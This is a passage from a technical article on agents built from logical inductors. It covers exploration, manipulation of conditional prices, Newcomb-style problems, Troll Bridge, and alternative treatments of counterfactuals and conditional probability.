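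Since the agent doesn't go left, the pessimist gets its stake back. The blocker loses what it paid, because it bought shares in a false sentence. The booster also loses its money if right turns out to be worthless, but profits if right wins often enough. Suppose the blocker needs ten shares each time and the booster needs ten contracts.

| Day | Agent explores if "left" costs less than | Price of "left" | Blocker's loss | Booster's largest possible loss |
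|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| All such days | | | 1.22 | 1.11 |

With 1.22 dollars to lose, the blocker can keep the exploration rule from ever applying on these days. The pessimist has a lot at stake until each refund arrives, but the days are so far apart that it can collect each refund before making the next bet. Its possible loss therefore stays bounded, like the others', and a market that includes all three can still be a logical inductor.

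On all other days, the agent may explore normally and learn that left is better. It then goes left on nearly all of those days, but still goes right on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. This affects only six of the first million days, which may not matter much unless the choice is most important on those days. *Density Zero Exploration* gives a hypothetical example of this with the powers of 2.

Replacing the price rule with actual randomness doesn't help either. An agent that explores with probability $1/n$ on day $n$ can expect to explore $1/10+1/100+1/1000+\dots$, or about 0.11, times on the affected days, so it most likely never explores on any of them. If the probability falls more slowly, the traders only have to choose sparser days. According to Garrabrant, they can do this for any rate that goes to zero and that a program can compute quickly.

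His remedy is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a trader could pick out. Give each efficiently computable infinite set $X$ of days a positive weight $p(X)$, so that the weights add up to 1. On day $n$, explore with probability

$$\sum_X p(X)\,X_n,\qquad\text{where } X_n=\begin{cases}1/k & \text{if } n \text{ is the } k\text{-th day in } X,\\ 0 & \text{if } n \text{ is not in } X.\end{cases}$$

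Suppose the set of days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has weight 1/1,000. The millionth day is the sixth in this set, so the agent explores on that day with probability at least 1/6,000, instead of 1/1,000,000. To prevent this exploration, the blocker would have to hold the price of "left" above $1/(1000k)$ on the $k$-th day in the set. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so the blocker's losses would too. The overall rate of exploration still falls to zero, because each set's contribution shrinks over time and the weights add up to 1.

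The infinite total builds up very slowly, though. With a weight of 1/1,000, the agent would have to go through about $10^{434}$ days of this kind before the set's own contribution reached one expected exploration. Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, this one has no useful deadline.

The obvious proof that the agent explores infinitely often on a set of days also has a gap, which *A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) points out. The proof supposes that the agent doesn't, and has a trader sell shares in "the agent explores" on each of those days. The prices have an infinite sum, so the trader should make unlimited profit. But if the results take ever longer to arrive, the trader must limit its risk, like a trader facing slow refutations, and may end up with only a finite income. A later note on the post closes the gap by assuming that a fast program can compute a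 limit on the delay. One can then choose a sparser set of days on which each result arrives before the next sale. The agent explores infinitely often on those days too, because that set has its own weight.

Rare exploration also makes the agent's estimates less accurate. *Musings on Exploration* (Appel 2018) cites a theorem that, for a different kind of bounded reasoner, the error in a conditional estimate grows as the condition's probability shrinks. Conditional prices have the same weakness, since small price errors affect them more when the condition's price is low.

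### What the agent learns from acting at random

Even an agent that explores enough may learn the wrong thing, which Garrabrant considers a larger problem than the harm from bad actions. The agent can go left because left looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. Exploration shows it what happens when it goes left unexpectedly, which may differ from what would happen if it routinely went left, especially if someone else is trying to predict it.

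In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent's opponent has about as much computing power as the agent and tries to imitate it, so the opponent cooperates when it expects the agent to cooperate and defects when it expects the agent to defect. In the long run, the agent does best by cooperating reliably, which earns it 2 points a round.

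Suppose the agent starts out cooperating and defects only when it explores. The opponent can't foresee those rounds, so it cooperates, and the agent gets 3 points. The conditional value of defecting is therefore 3, against 2 for cooperating, and the agent begins to defect regularly. The opponent gradually comes to expect this and defects as well, so the agent gets 1 point a round. When the agent explores by cooperating, the opponent defects as usual and the agent gets 0. All of the agent's data are accurate, but they show a higher value for defecting than for cooperating, so it keeps defecting.

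The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give the usual version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The player may take both boxes or just the opaque one. A very good predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take just that box.

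In Garrabrant's version, the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. On day $n$ the agent takes an amount $A_n$, either 5 or 10, and its utility is

$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\cdot\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)}{1000}.$$

The agent gets a little more for taking the 10 than for taking the 5, but it gets much more if the market predicts that it will take the 5. Its exploration rate is 1 percent, so the market can't assign either choice a probability above 99 percent.

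| | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of "the agent takes the 5" is 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Price of "the agent takes the 5" is 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The agent would get a utility of 0.104 by taking the 5 nearly every day. But when it explored by taking the 10, it would get 0.109, because the price stays the same whether or not it explores. So it switches to the 10, the market price adjusts, and its utility drops to 0.011. On the rare days when it then takes the 5, it gets only 0.006. The agent ends up almost always taking the 10, for about a tenth of the utility it could have had by almost always taking the 5.

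Now suppose a much more powerful predictor correctly predicts which days the agent will explore. Taking the 5 would then always yield 0.105 and taking the 10 would always yield 0.010, even on exploration days, so the agent would learn to take the 5. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee its exploration.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that compares conditional values normally takes only the opaque box, because its choice is evidence of what the predictor expected. Many philosophers defend taking both boxes, because the prediction is already fixed. When the agent explores by choosing at random, its choice is no longer evidence of the prediction, much as a randomised trial breaks the link between who takes a drug and who was healthy to begin with. An agent that learns from its own random choices therefore acts as if it couldn't influence the prediction,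 even if its designers intended otherwise.

This also happens to reinforcement learners, programs that learn the value of each action by trial and error. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues, which shows that when the environment responds to the agent's policy, these learners can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one that still looks best after the environment has responded to it. Taking the 5 is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's game, because the 10 looks better whenever the market gives a high probability to the agent taking the 5.

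*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes learning agents that come to take only the opaque box. Such an agent must consider every efficiently computable hypothesis about what to do. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must repeatedly do what it recommends, and may reject it only if the rewards fall well short of the predictions. The paper proves that if some option yields at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward comes to be at least that high. The option must yield that reward even when the agent is only testing a hypothesis, so a predictor has to foresee those tests for the opaque box to be full. In Garrabrant's game, taking the 5 unexpectedly yields just 0.006, so the theorem wouldn't guarantee the agent 0.104.

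Oesterheld and colleagues think randomisation would also solve this problem for an agent that maximises expected utility with a logical inductor, but they don't want to require it of rational agents. A common reason to randomise is to minimise regret, the gap between the reward an agent got and what it would have got by choosing otherwise. They argue that minimising regret can require an agent to minimise the rewards it actually obtains.

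Garrabrant's second obstacle is a game where exploration fails even though the predictor is powerful enough to foresee it. Each day someone flips a coin, and only the agent sees the result. The agent takes the 5 or the 10 as before, but it also gets a bonus of 0.1 when the coin lands heads if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the 5 on tails. The best policy is to take the 5 on tails and the 10 on heads, which yields 0.005 on tails and 0.110 on heads, or 0.0575 on average. But when the agent explores, it finds that the 10 yields 0.005 more than the 5 whichever way the coin landed. It therefore always takes the 10, which yields 0.010 on average. Exploration fails because it compares actions after the agent has seen the coin, while the bonus depends on what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way.

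### Exploring early

Since the trouble comes from acting unpredictably, the agent could try exploring predictably instead. Demski (2017), in *Predictable Exploration*, describes two problems with this. If the agent's own inductor can predict the exploration, then on most days the untried action again has a price close to zero, and its conditional value is as unreliable as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who can see that the agent is about to cooperate may also defect.

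For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski suggests exploring policies instead of single actions. For instance, the agent might try a policy of cooperating with a slightly higher probability than it thinks the opponent will. An opponent who can see this policy has a reason to cooperate. But a shrewder opponent could still defect until the agent adopted an even more generous policy.

Demski has the agent decide at an early stage of the market, before the inductor can predict when the agent will explore, so no action has a negligible price. Someone who runs the market for longer can predict this, so the agent sees how others respond when they know what it will do.

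*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) applies this to Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor will do, and once it knows whether the opaque box is full, taking both boxes looks better either way. If the agent explores on the basis of its late prices, the predictor can't predict the exploration, which then confirms that taking both boxes pays more. If the agent instead runs its market briefly, chooses a policy and sticks to it, a predictor with enough time can follow those early steps. The opaque box is then full whenever the agent explores by taking it alone and empty whenever it explores by taking both, so the agent learns to take one box.

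This approach also solves the problem of choosing between 5 and 10 dollars, and it can handle the coin game if the coin stands for a mathematical fact that the early market can't yet compute. It doesn't solve Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which a troll punishes the agent for exploring.

In policy selection, the agent has to keep to its early choice. If it runs the market for longer and compares conditional prices again, the market will by then predict the agent's action, and the probability of the alternative will be back near zero. The agent also has to choose early enough for the predictor to work out its choice, but late enough for the market's prices to be reasonable. Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" and has no principled way of choosing the moment. Choosing earlier works with more predictors, but the agent then takes longer to learn reasonable policies.

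### Actions that can't be undone

So far, a bad action has lost the agent a day's reward. Appel objects to exploration because some actions do much more harm, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or flying downward near the ground. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each decision has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 decisions.

Letting the exploration rate fall over time doesn't solve this. If the agent explores at random and the probabilities have an infinite sum, it will eventually take the fatal action, however slowly the sum grows. If the sum is finite, the agent may never take it. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it survives forever with a probability of about 29 percent. But the sum must be infinite to bankrupt a trader who lies about a good action. Until the agent can tell a fatal action from a good one that a trader has made look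 fatal, it can't be sure of both avoiding fatal actions and discovering good ones.

This conflict doesn't show up in the usual setting for logical-inductor agents, because each day has its own utility and nothing the agent does today can lower the utility of later days. Appel would rather have an agent that adds up utility over time and explores only if it expects the knowledge to be worth the loss. AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs up all computable environments, works like this. But he admits that such an agent can also get stuck. Leike and Hutter showed that if AIXI initially considers it very likely that any departure from a certain script leads to permanent misery, it follows the script and never learns whether that belief was true, just as the agent at the fork never learns what happens if it goes left.

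Appel proposes letting a human choose whenever the agent suspects a trap. By watching the human, the agent can rule out many imaginary dangers without testing them, and it needs less help over time. This relies on the human knowing which actions are safe.

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* thinks exploration is less reckless than it sounds, because a logical inductor learns mostly from agents that are similar to the current one but simpler. A very large agent can work out what happened when a slightly smaller one explored, so each agent has only a small chance of doing something fatal. Appel replies that this doesn't reduce total exploration over all time. The commenter's point does help if the simpler agents exist only as calculations, but if they are earlier versions of an agent that acts in the real world, one of them has to take the fatal action.

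The best argument for exploration is that in some worlds nothing else would work. If the payoffs of a row of levers are unrelated, you can't learn what one pays by pulling the others, so you have to pull it. A commenter on *What would I do?* gives the example of a universe where the laws of physics break to reward you for diving into a sewer. Without exploration you would never find out, since you have no other reason to dive in. To be sure of finding the best action in every computable world, an agent would have to try the sewer too.

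An agent can often do without such experiments if it makes some assumptions about how the world works. If the same simple laws hold everywhere, it can learn about a nuclear arsenal from small tests in uninhabited places, as Appel suggests, without launching it. People seem to rely on regularities like these all the time. But the logical induction criterion doesn't require a market to apply what it has learned about other actions to one the agent never takes, and a trader earns nothing by doing so.

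## Refunded bets and separate counterfactual securities

Agents explore to get data about actions they rarely take. But Eisenstat showed, with a puzzle called Troll Bridge, that an agent with plenty of good data about an action can still have a terrible conditional price for it. In response, Demski has suggested two kinds of asset that could replace the ratio of prices. One is a refunded bet that traders buy and sell as a single item, and the other is an unrefunded bet on what would have happened.

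### A proof that keeps the agent off the bridge

In *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019), an agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for "a dumb reason", such as unsound logic, and otherwise does nothing.

| What the agent does | Utility |
|---|---|
| Crosses for a good reason | 10 |
| Wades through the stream | 0 |
| Crosses for a dumb reason | −10 |

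The agent takes the option with the higher expected utility, and wades if the two are equal. But an expectation conditional on crossing is undefined when crossing has probability zero, so the agent needs an extreme form of exploration, in which it takes any option it gives a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. An agent with consistent logic never has to use the rule, so it seems it could cross and collect 10.

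However, the agent is also certain of everything its logic proves. Let $K$ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The agent can reason as follows.

1. Suppose my logic proves $K$, and suppose I cross.
2. Since I'm certain of $K$, I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. So I didn't cross because crossing looked better.
3. The only other thing that could have made me cross is the zero-probability rule.
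4. The troll blows up the bridge in that case, so I get −10.
5. So if my logic proves $K$, then $K$ is true.

By Löb's theorem, a logic that can prove step 5 can also prove $K$ itself. The agent is now certain that crossing would earn it −10, so it wades. The size of the loss makes no difference, because the agent regards the explosion as certain if it crosses. It would give up 10 to avoid losing even 0.000001.

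In a market, this proof determines the conditional price whatever the earlier prices were. Let B be "the agent crosses" and A be "its utility is −10", so that $K$ rules out the case where B is true and A is false. Suppose "A and B" costs 0.009 dollars and "not A, and B" costs 0.891, so the conditional price of A given B is 0.01. Once the deductive process publishes $K$, "not A, and B" is false in every plausible world. Traders can then sell shares in it without tying up any money, so its price drops to zero and the conditional price of A given B becomes 0.009/0.009 = 1. No manipulator has to spend anything, and a rich trader who believed the bridge was safe couldn't prevent the change.

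*Troll Bridge* also considers an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor and faces a new bridge every day, with a troll that punishes exploration. Demski says this agent might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop crossing. He leaves out the derivation, which needs more care than the argument above because Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, while the agent has found only finitely many on any given day.

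Readers of the post disagree about whether the agent is making a mistake. One defends an agent that crosses only if it can prove crossing is a good idea. Such a proof would amount to a proof that the agent's own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge really would blow up if the agent crossed. Demski is inclined to accept this defense for an agent that acts only on proofs, but not for one that can take a calculated risk. He compares the second agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects it, reasoning that only poor players give up their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate.

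The agent could avoid the proof by dropping the zero-probability rule, but it would then be vulnerable to the kind of proof that makes an agent take 5 dollars instead of 10. It could also follow its logic a little more loosely. Demski finds this unprincipled, because every other consideration favours bringing prices closer to what the logic proves.

### A refunded bet that traders can't take apart

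*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) sketches two possible solutions but doesn't work out the mathematics of either. One is to make the conditional contract a separate asset, instead of having traders build it from shares in "A and B" and "not B".

Listing the contract separately changes nothing by itself, because arbitrage forces its price to equal the ratio. Suppose the contract sells for $s$, while the share prices imply a lower conditional price $r$. A trader can sell the contract and buy the package of shares that pays the same, which is one share in "A and B" and $s$ shares in "not B". The trader keeps

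$$s-\bigl[\mathbb{P}(A\wedge B)+s\,(1-\mathbb{P}(B))\bigr]=\mathbb{P}(B)\,(s-r).$$

If B costs 0.0001 dollars, the contract costs 0.9 dollars and the ratio is 0.1, the profit per trade is 0.00008 dollars. But the package pays exactly what the trader owes in every plausible world, so the trade ties up no money, and a trader could repeat it a million times to make 80 dollars. The contract's price must therefore equal the ratio however little B costs, unless B costs nothing, because then the trade makes no profit.

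A proof that B implies A would thus push the contract's price to 1 along with the ratio. This also follows more directly, because someone who buys the contract for 10 cents after such a proof can't lose. They get 1 dollar if B is true and their 10 cents back if B is false. The logical induction criterion counts gains in every plausible world, so a trader that bought more and more of these contracts on new conditions each day would exploit the market, even if every condition turned out to be false and it only ever got its stakes back.

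The agent can cross the bridge only if the contract's price can differ from what such a proof implies. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski suggests binding the two halves of the contract together so that traders can't sell them separately, and paying out only once the condition is "satisfied or refuted". A trader who bought the contract on disaster because of $K$ would then make money only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. Since that doesn't happen in Troll Bridge, the trader never gets rich enough to force the price up. Demski admits that this "sounds like a huge hack".

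A commenter asked how an ordinary market ever corrects a contradiction if bets work like this. If the deductive process proves A, the commenter argued, nothing seems to settle the bets on "not A", so their price could stay at 70 cents. Demski answered that traders get credit for whatever their holdings are certain to be worth. Suppose the deductive process has proved "A or B", and a trader's bets will pay 10 dollars if A is true and 2 dollars if B is true. The trader can spend 2 dollars immediately. Traders can therefore profit from contradictions before the bets pay out. The commenter wasn't convinced, because whoever runs the market has to interpret the proofs and would go bankrupt if the logic were inconsistent.

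Demski would prefer to judge whether traders exploit a market only by the wealth they actually accumulate, not by what they would have in some plausible world. By that definition, a trader whose stakes always come back has gained nothing, so the market doesn't have to raise the price of the contract on disaster. He mentions an unpublished proof that the two definitions give the same result for the existing algorithm and for other "reasonable" logical inductors. But that algorithm doesn't trade bound contracts, and the definitions would give different results for a trader who always gets its stakes back.

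Demski calls the change "a radical rejection of the ratio formula for conditional probability". It also has a practical drawback. A short proof of what taking the 10 dollars yields could protect an agent from the rich trader who makes that action look worthless. If such proofs no longer moved the contract's price, that trader could keep selling it for 1 cent. Demski expects the inductor to learn that a proof of "B implies A" usually makes the contract a good bet, with an exception for bridges that keep turning out to be safe, but traders can learn this only from conditions that come true.

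So the agent must still take every action occasionally. Demski doubts that a bet voided when its condition is false can give usable values for conditions with probability zero, though he would like to be wrong. He therefore keeps the zero-probability rule, even though the troll punishes it. He thinks the agent can cross anyway, because step 2 of the proof no longer works. Even if the agent is certain of $K$, crossing may still have a higher value than wading under the contracts, in which case the agent crosses for a good reason.

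Demski doesn't discuss manipulation here, but judging by the payouts, a poor trader would find a bound contract's price much harder to move. Suppose a manipulator wants to hold the price at 0.1 while other traders think it should be 0.9 and will bet on it. The manipulator could lose 0.9 dollars on each contract it sells, while the buyer stakes only 0.1, so it needs 9 dollars for every dollar the buyers stake. When it could buy shares in "not A, and B" at 0.00081 dollars, it needed only one dollar to match about 1,200 dollars staked by sellers. But the bound contract refunds the manipulator's whole stake if B is false, so a rich manipulator could still hold the price at 0.1 forever.

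### A bet on what would have happened

Demski's other idea is to trade shares in counterfactuals, such as "if the agent took one box, it would get 10 dollars". He writes $C(A\mid B)$ for "if B were true, A would be true" and treats it as a new kind of sentence, with one firm constraint:

$$C(A\mid B)\wedge B\;\rightarrow\;A.$$

If B is true, the counterfactual can be true only if A is also true. If B is false, few restrictions apply to the counterfactual. Demski compares this to probability theory, whose axioms limit how beliefs may fit together but leave open which beliefs to start with.

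The agent takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation. Calculating this expectation doesn't require dividing by the price of B, so it exists even for an action that the agent is certain not to take. A proof that crossing leads to disaster need not lower the counterfactual expectation of crossing, so the Troll Bridge proof fails at step 2, as it does with bound contracts. The agent also doesn't need an exploration rule, since it experiments only when it thinks the value of the information outweighs what it gives up.

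But an agent like this may fail to learn from its experiments. Demski's example is a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the small box holds 1 dollar and the big box holds 10 dollars if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. An agent that takes only the big box always gets 10 dollars, and an agent that takes both always gets 1. Let $p$ be the price of "the agent takes one box". Some traders bet according to the physical hypothesis that the choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Others bet according to the logical hypothesis that the contents always match the choice.

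| | One box would yield | Both boxes would yield |
|---|---|---|
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |
| Physical hypothesis | $10p$ | $1+10p$ |
| Physical hypothesis when $p=0.5$ | 5 | 6 |
| Physical hypothesis after the agent takes one box | 10 | 11 |
| Physical hypothesis after the agent takes both | 0 | 1 |

If the agent is sure to take both boxes, both hypotheses correctly predict that it will get 1 dollar, so the outcome doesn't show which hypothesis is right. They disagree about the payoff of the action the agent actually takes only when the market is unsure which action that will be.

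Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and the traders with the physical hypothesis have most of the money. For simplicity, let a share in each action be worth as many dollars as the action would yield. The one-box share then costs 5 dollars and the two-box share costs 6. A trader with the logical hypothesis buys the first and sells the second. The agent takes one box and gets 10 dollars, so the trader gains 5 dollars on the one-box share. But the richer traders now conclude that the big box was full and that taking both would have yielded 11. The price of the two-box share rises from 6 to 11, and the trader loses 5 dollars on it.

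If the agent had taken both boxes, the trader would have gained 5 dollars on the two-box share, but the price of the one-box share would have dropped from 5 to 0. The gains and losses cancel for every value of $p$:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{one box:}\quad &(10-10p)-\bigl(11-(1+10p)\bigr)=0,\\ \text{both boxes:}\quad &\bigl((1+10p)-1\bigr)-(10p-0)=0.\end{aligned}$$

So the trader with the right hypothesis makes no money, and the traders with the wrong one lose none. If the bet on the untaken action were refunded, the trader with the right hypothesis would instead gain $10-10p$ when the agent takes one box and $10p$ when it takes both. That averages $20p(1-p)$, or 5 dollars a day when $p$ is 0.5. The traders with the physical hypothesis would keep losing money until they no longer set the prices.

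These calculations assume that the price of the share in the untaken action follows the physical hypothesis. Nothing ever settles that share, so it is worth whatever someone will pay for it, like a share in a sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted. A commenter pointed out that if two groups of traders always disagree about such a share, the market could balance at any price between their valuations. If the two-box share had stayed at 6 dollars, the trader with the logical hypothesis would have kept its 5 dollars. Demski replied that he hadn't proved that the physical hypothesis survives, but had only tried and failed to show that its supporters lose money.

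Eisenstat at one point defended the physical hypothesis as reasonable. Perhaps the predictor fills the big box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. The agent couldn't test this, since every test would be an experiment. Demski agrees that learning would be impossible in such a world, but he doesn't think this justifies a rule that also prevents learning in the ordinary version of the problem.

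A share in a counterfactual would be harder to manipulate than a ratio of prices in one respect. Its price can stay at, say, 50 cents when the condition's price falls to nearly zero, so nobody can move it with a fraction of a cent. But if the agent never takes the action, no outcome ever proves the manipulator wrong. The manipulator can even get its money back by reselling the share if enough other traders have come to accept the price.

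### Buying a bet for two cents and selling it for one

Demski also gives a Dutch book argument against letting counterfactual expectations differ from conditional ones at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this kind of argument to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability".

In the same version of Newcomb's problem, an agent with the physical hypothesis might think it is equally likely to take one box or both. Its counterfactual expectation for taking both is then 6 dollars, but its conditional expectation is 1 dollar because it knows the predictor is perfect. A bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can take its money in two steps.

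1. Before the choice, the bookmaker offers a bet for 2 cents. If the agent takes both boxes, the bet pays 6 dollars minus whatever the agent finds in them. If it takes one box, the bet pays nothing. The agent values the bet by its conditional expectation, at $0.5\times(6-1)=2.50$ dollars, and buys it.
2. As the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 1 cent. The agent now uses counterfactual expectations. If it takes both boxes, it expects to find 6 dollars in them, so it expects nothing from the bet. If it takes one box, the bet is worthless anyway. It is therefore better off selling, whichever action it chooses.

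The agent loses 1 cent whatever it does. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a related argument against causal decision theory, which recommends choosing actions based on what they would cause. They describe a single choice in which people who follow the theory lose money on average, then extend it to a series of choices that forms a Dutch book.

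Demski's argument assumes that the agent gives the action a positive probability just before choosing. It also assumes that the bets are small enough to leave everything else unchanged, including how likely the agent is to take each action. In general, the agent values the first bet at

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{action})\times\bigl|\text{counterfactual expectation}-\text{conditional expectation}\bigr|,$$

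so this is the most the bookmaker can take. As an earlier version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski, 2019), points out, the loss is proportional to the probability of the action, so disagreement becomes easier to tolerate as the action becomes less likely. Suppose an agent gives going left a probability of 0.0004, with a counterfactual expectation of 0.9 and a conditional expectation of 0.1. It can lose at most 0.00032 dollars. The arbitrage between contracts and shares also yielded a tiny profit, but a trader could repeat it a million times. The bookmaker can't, because large bets on the agent's action would give the agent a reason to act differently. If the action has probability zero, there is nothing to win at all. The argument is therefore weakest for the actions whose conditional prices are cheapest to manipulate.

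A more basic objection is that the agent's uncertainty about its own action may come only from forced exploration. Suppose the agent intends to take one box and takes both only when exploration forces it to. The first bet is valuable because of those forced cases. But the agent isn't choosing in those cases, so it doesn't choose to sell the bet back. It sells only when it takes one box, and the bet is worthless then. So the agent can profit when it explores, and the bookmaker no longer has a sure profit.

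Demski replies that even an agent that follows a fixed rule may not know what it will do, because a logical inductor can't predict its own prices exactly. Demski also argues that a theory of rational choice should lead agents that explore to good choices too, whereas here it leads them to accept a sure loss. Neither reply helps much when the market has correctly come to price an action as almost impossible.

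For such actions he relies on the agent's curiosity. If the two expectations keep disagreeing, the agent can learn something valuable by taking the action, so a patient agent should keep trying it until they agree. This works only if the agent isn't afraid of traps. An agent that thinks the untried action might be fatal has good reason to avoid it, and its two expectations may then differ forever.

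### Two values that agree without being the same

Troll Bridge seems to show that an agent shouldn't act on conditional expectations, while the Dutch book argument seems to show that it shouldn't depart from them. Demski reconciles the two by having counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in practice, without computing one from the other.

Suppose the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for wading. They agree, so a bookmaker has no difference to exploit. Now suppose, as step 1 of the Troll Bridge proof does, that the agent's logic proves $K$. The conditional expectation of crossing then drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. If it does, the agent still crosses, and the troll lets it pass. So a proof of $K$ wouldn't make $K$ true, Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the agent never finds a proof of $K$. The conditional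 expectation therefore stays at 10 too, and the two expectations would differ only if the agent proved $K$, which never happens.

A stricter troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations would differ. Demski considers this an unfair problem rather than a counterexample. Agents that act on conditional expectations don't cross, and this troll would punish all other agents, so no agent could get the 10.

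The same commenter who questioned the Newcomb calculation imagined another troll, which blows up the bridge if the system that produces the agent's counterfactual expectations is inconsistent. If that system draws inferences much as ordinary logic does, the agent can repeat the whole proof inside it. Demski agrees that this is a serious concern. He would keep the system so weak that a proof of "B implies A" doesn't settle the counterfactual, but he concedes that an agent could still be misled by the proof if the wrong traders started with most of the money.

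The commenter also doubts that expecting 10 from crossing solves the problem. An agent that initially expects −10 never crosses, and the commenter considers it right too, because the bridge would blow up if it did cross. On this view, giving an agent an initial expectation of 10 supplies the answer and skips the confusing part of the problem. Demski would like agents to learn from repeated experience that crossing is safe, but he hasn't constructed counterfactuals that are free enough to get the agent past the troll and still come to match the conditional expectations. Bound contracts are one of his candidates, because their refunds let traders with the right hypothesis win in Newcomb's problem.

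### Conditional probability without the ratio

Philosophers and mathematicians questioned the ratio definition of conditional probability long before anyone applied it to logical inductors. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi, in 1955, and the philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), developed theories that take conditional probability as basic and treat ordinary probability as the special case where the condition is certain.

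In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), Alan Hájek argues that the ratio P(A and B)/P(B) can't define the probability of A given B, because conditional probabilities often exist where the ratio doesn't. If someone picks a point at random on the Earth's surface, the chance that it lies in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, seems to be one half. But the equator has no area, so the ratio is 0/0. The ratio can also be missing because the condition has no assigned probability. The probability that a fair coin lands heads, given that Hájek tosses it, is one half, even for someone who has no idea how likely he is to toss it.

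Popper's theory defines a value for every pair of sentences and connects the values by a product rule:

$$P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(A\mid B\wedge C)\;P(B\mid C).$$

If $C$ is certain, this becomes $P(A\wedge B)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)$. So whenever $B$ has a positive probability, however small, the conditional probability must equal the ratio $P(A\wedge B)/P(B)$. As Demski notes, philosophers generally still accept the ratio wherever it is defined. In a market that obeys Popper's rule, a manipulator can therefore lower the conditional price by buying cheap shares in "not $A$, and $B$". Treating the conditional price as basic doesn't prevent this, because the product rule requires the prices to be consistent but doesn't determine which of them must change.

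When B has probability zero, the rule becomes $0=P(A\mid B)\times 0$, which holds for any value of $P(A\mid B)$. The theory guarantees that the value exists, so an agent can compare it with the values of other actions. How hard the value is to move depends on the bets behind it, which Popper and Rényi's theories don't specify.

Popper's axioms may not give a useful probability when the condition is a false statement of arithmetic. They assign every sentence probability 1 given a contradiction, much as Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional price to 1 when the condition's price is 0. If the theorems of arithmetic hold under every condition, and the agent provably doesn't go left, then "the agent goes left" also counts as a contradiction. "The agent finds the prize" and "the agent finds no prize" would then both have probability 1 given that it goes left.

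A better value might come from general knowledge, as it does in Hájek's coin example. People are confident that the coin would land heads with probability one half if he tossed it because they know about coins in general, not because they have worked out how likely he is to toss this one. An agent that had learned from other forks in the road could be just as confident about what would happen if it went left. It could record that knowledge as a basic conditional probability, but the axioms would also allow any other number.

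## Reasoners that do not divide by the probability of the condition

Popper's axioms leave open what value an untaken action should have. Appel's *Counterfactual Induction* takes the value from the lengths of proofs. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, runs a separate market for each action. Oesterheld and colleagues describe agents that don't assign a value to the actions they don't take.

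### Values from the length of a proof

Appel has two reasons for giving up conditional probabilities. First, traders can disturb them cheaply when the condition is unlikely, and there are no good theorems limiting the damage. Second, people don't seem to compute them by dividing. Someone who wonders what a lumber shortage in Estonia would do to the price of pencils imagines the shortage and asks what happens to pencils, rather than estimating the probability of both the shortage and a price change and dividing by the probability of the shortage.

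His market therefore has a separate set of prices for each premise. A premise $A$ is a finite collection of sentences that must include the false assumption and any axioms the reasoner wants to use. The sentence $\varphi$ has price $\mathbb{P}_A(\varphi)$ in the imaginary world where $A$ holds.

Ordinary truth can't settle bets about that world, because a false premise implies everything. But the length of a proof of a contradiction from the premise depends on what else one assumes. Let $\ell(A,\varphi)$ be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from $A$ and $\varphi$ together. If adding $\varphi$ to $A$ makes the shortest proof much shorter, $\varphi$ fits badly with $A$ and should have a low value.

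Appel first tried dividing $\ell(A,\varphi)$ by the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from $A$ alone. This fails when $\varphi$ has little to do with $A$, because neither $\varphi$ nor "not $\varphi$" shortens the proof. Both then get the value 1, and traders can't profit from a price that fluctuates forever. If neither of the proofs being compared exists, the ratio is infinity over infinity.

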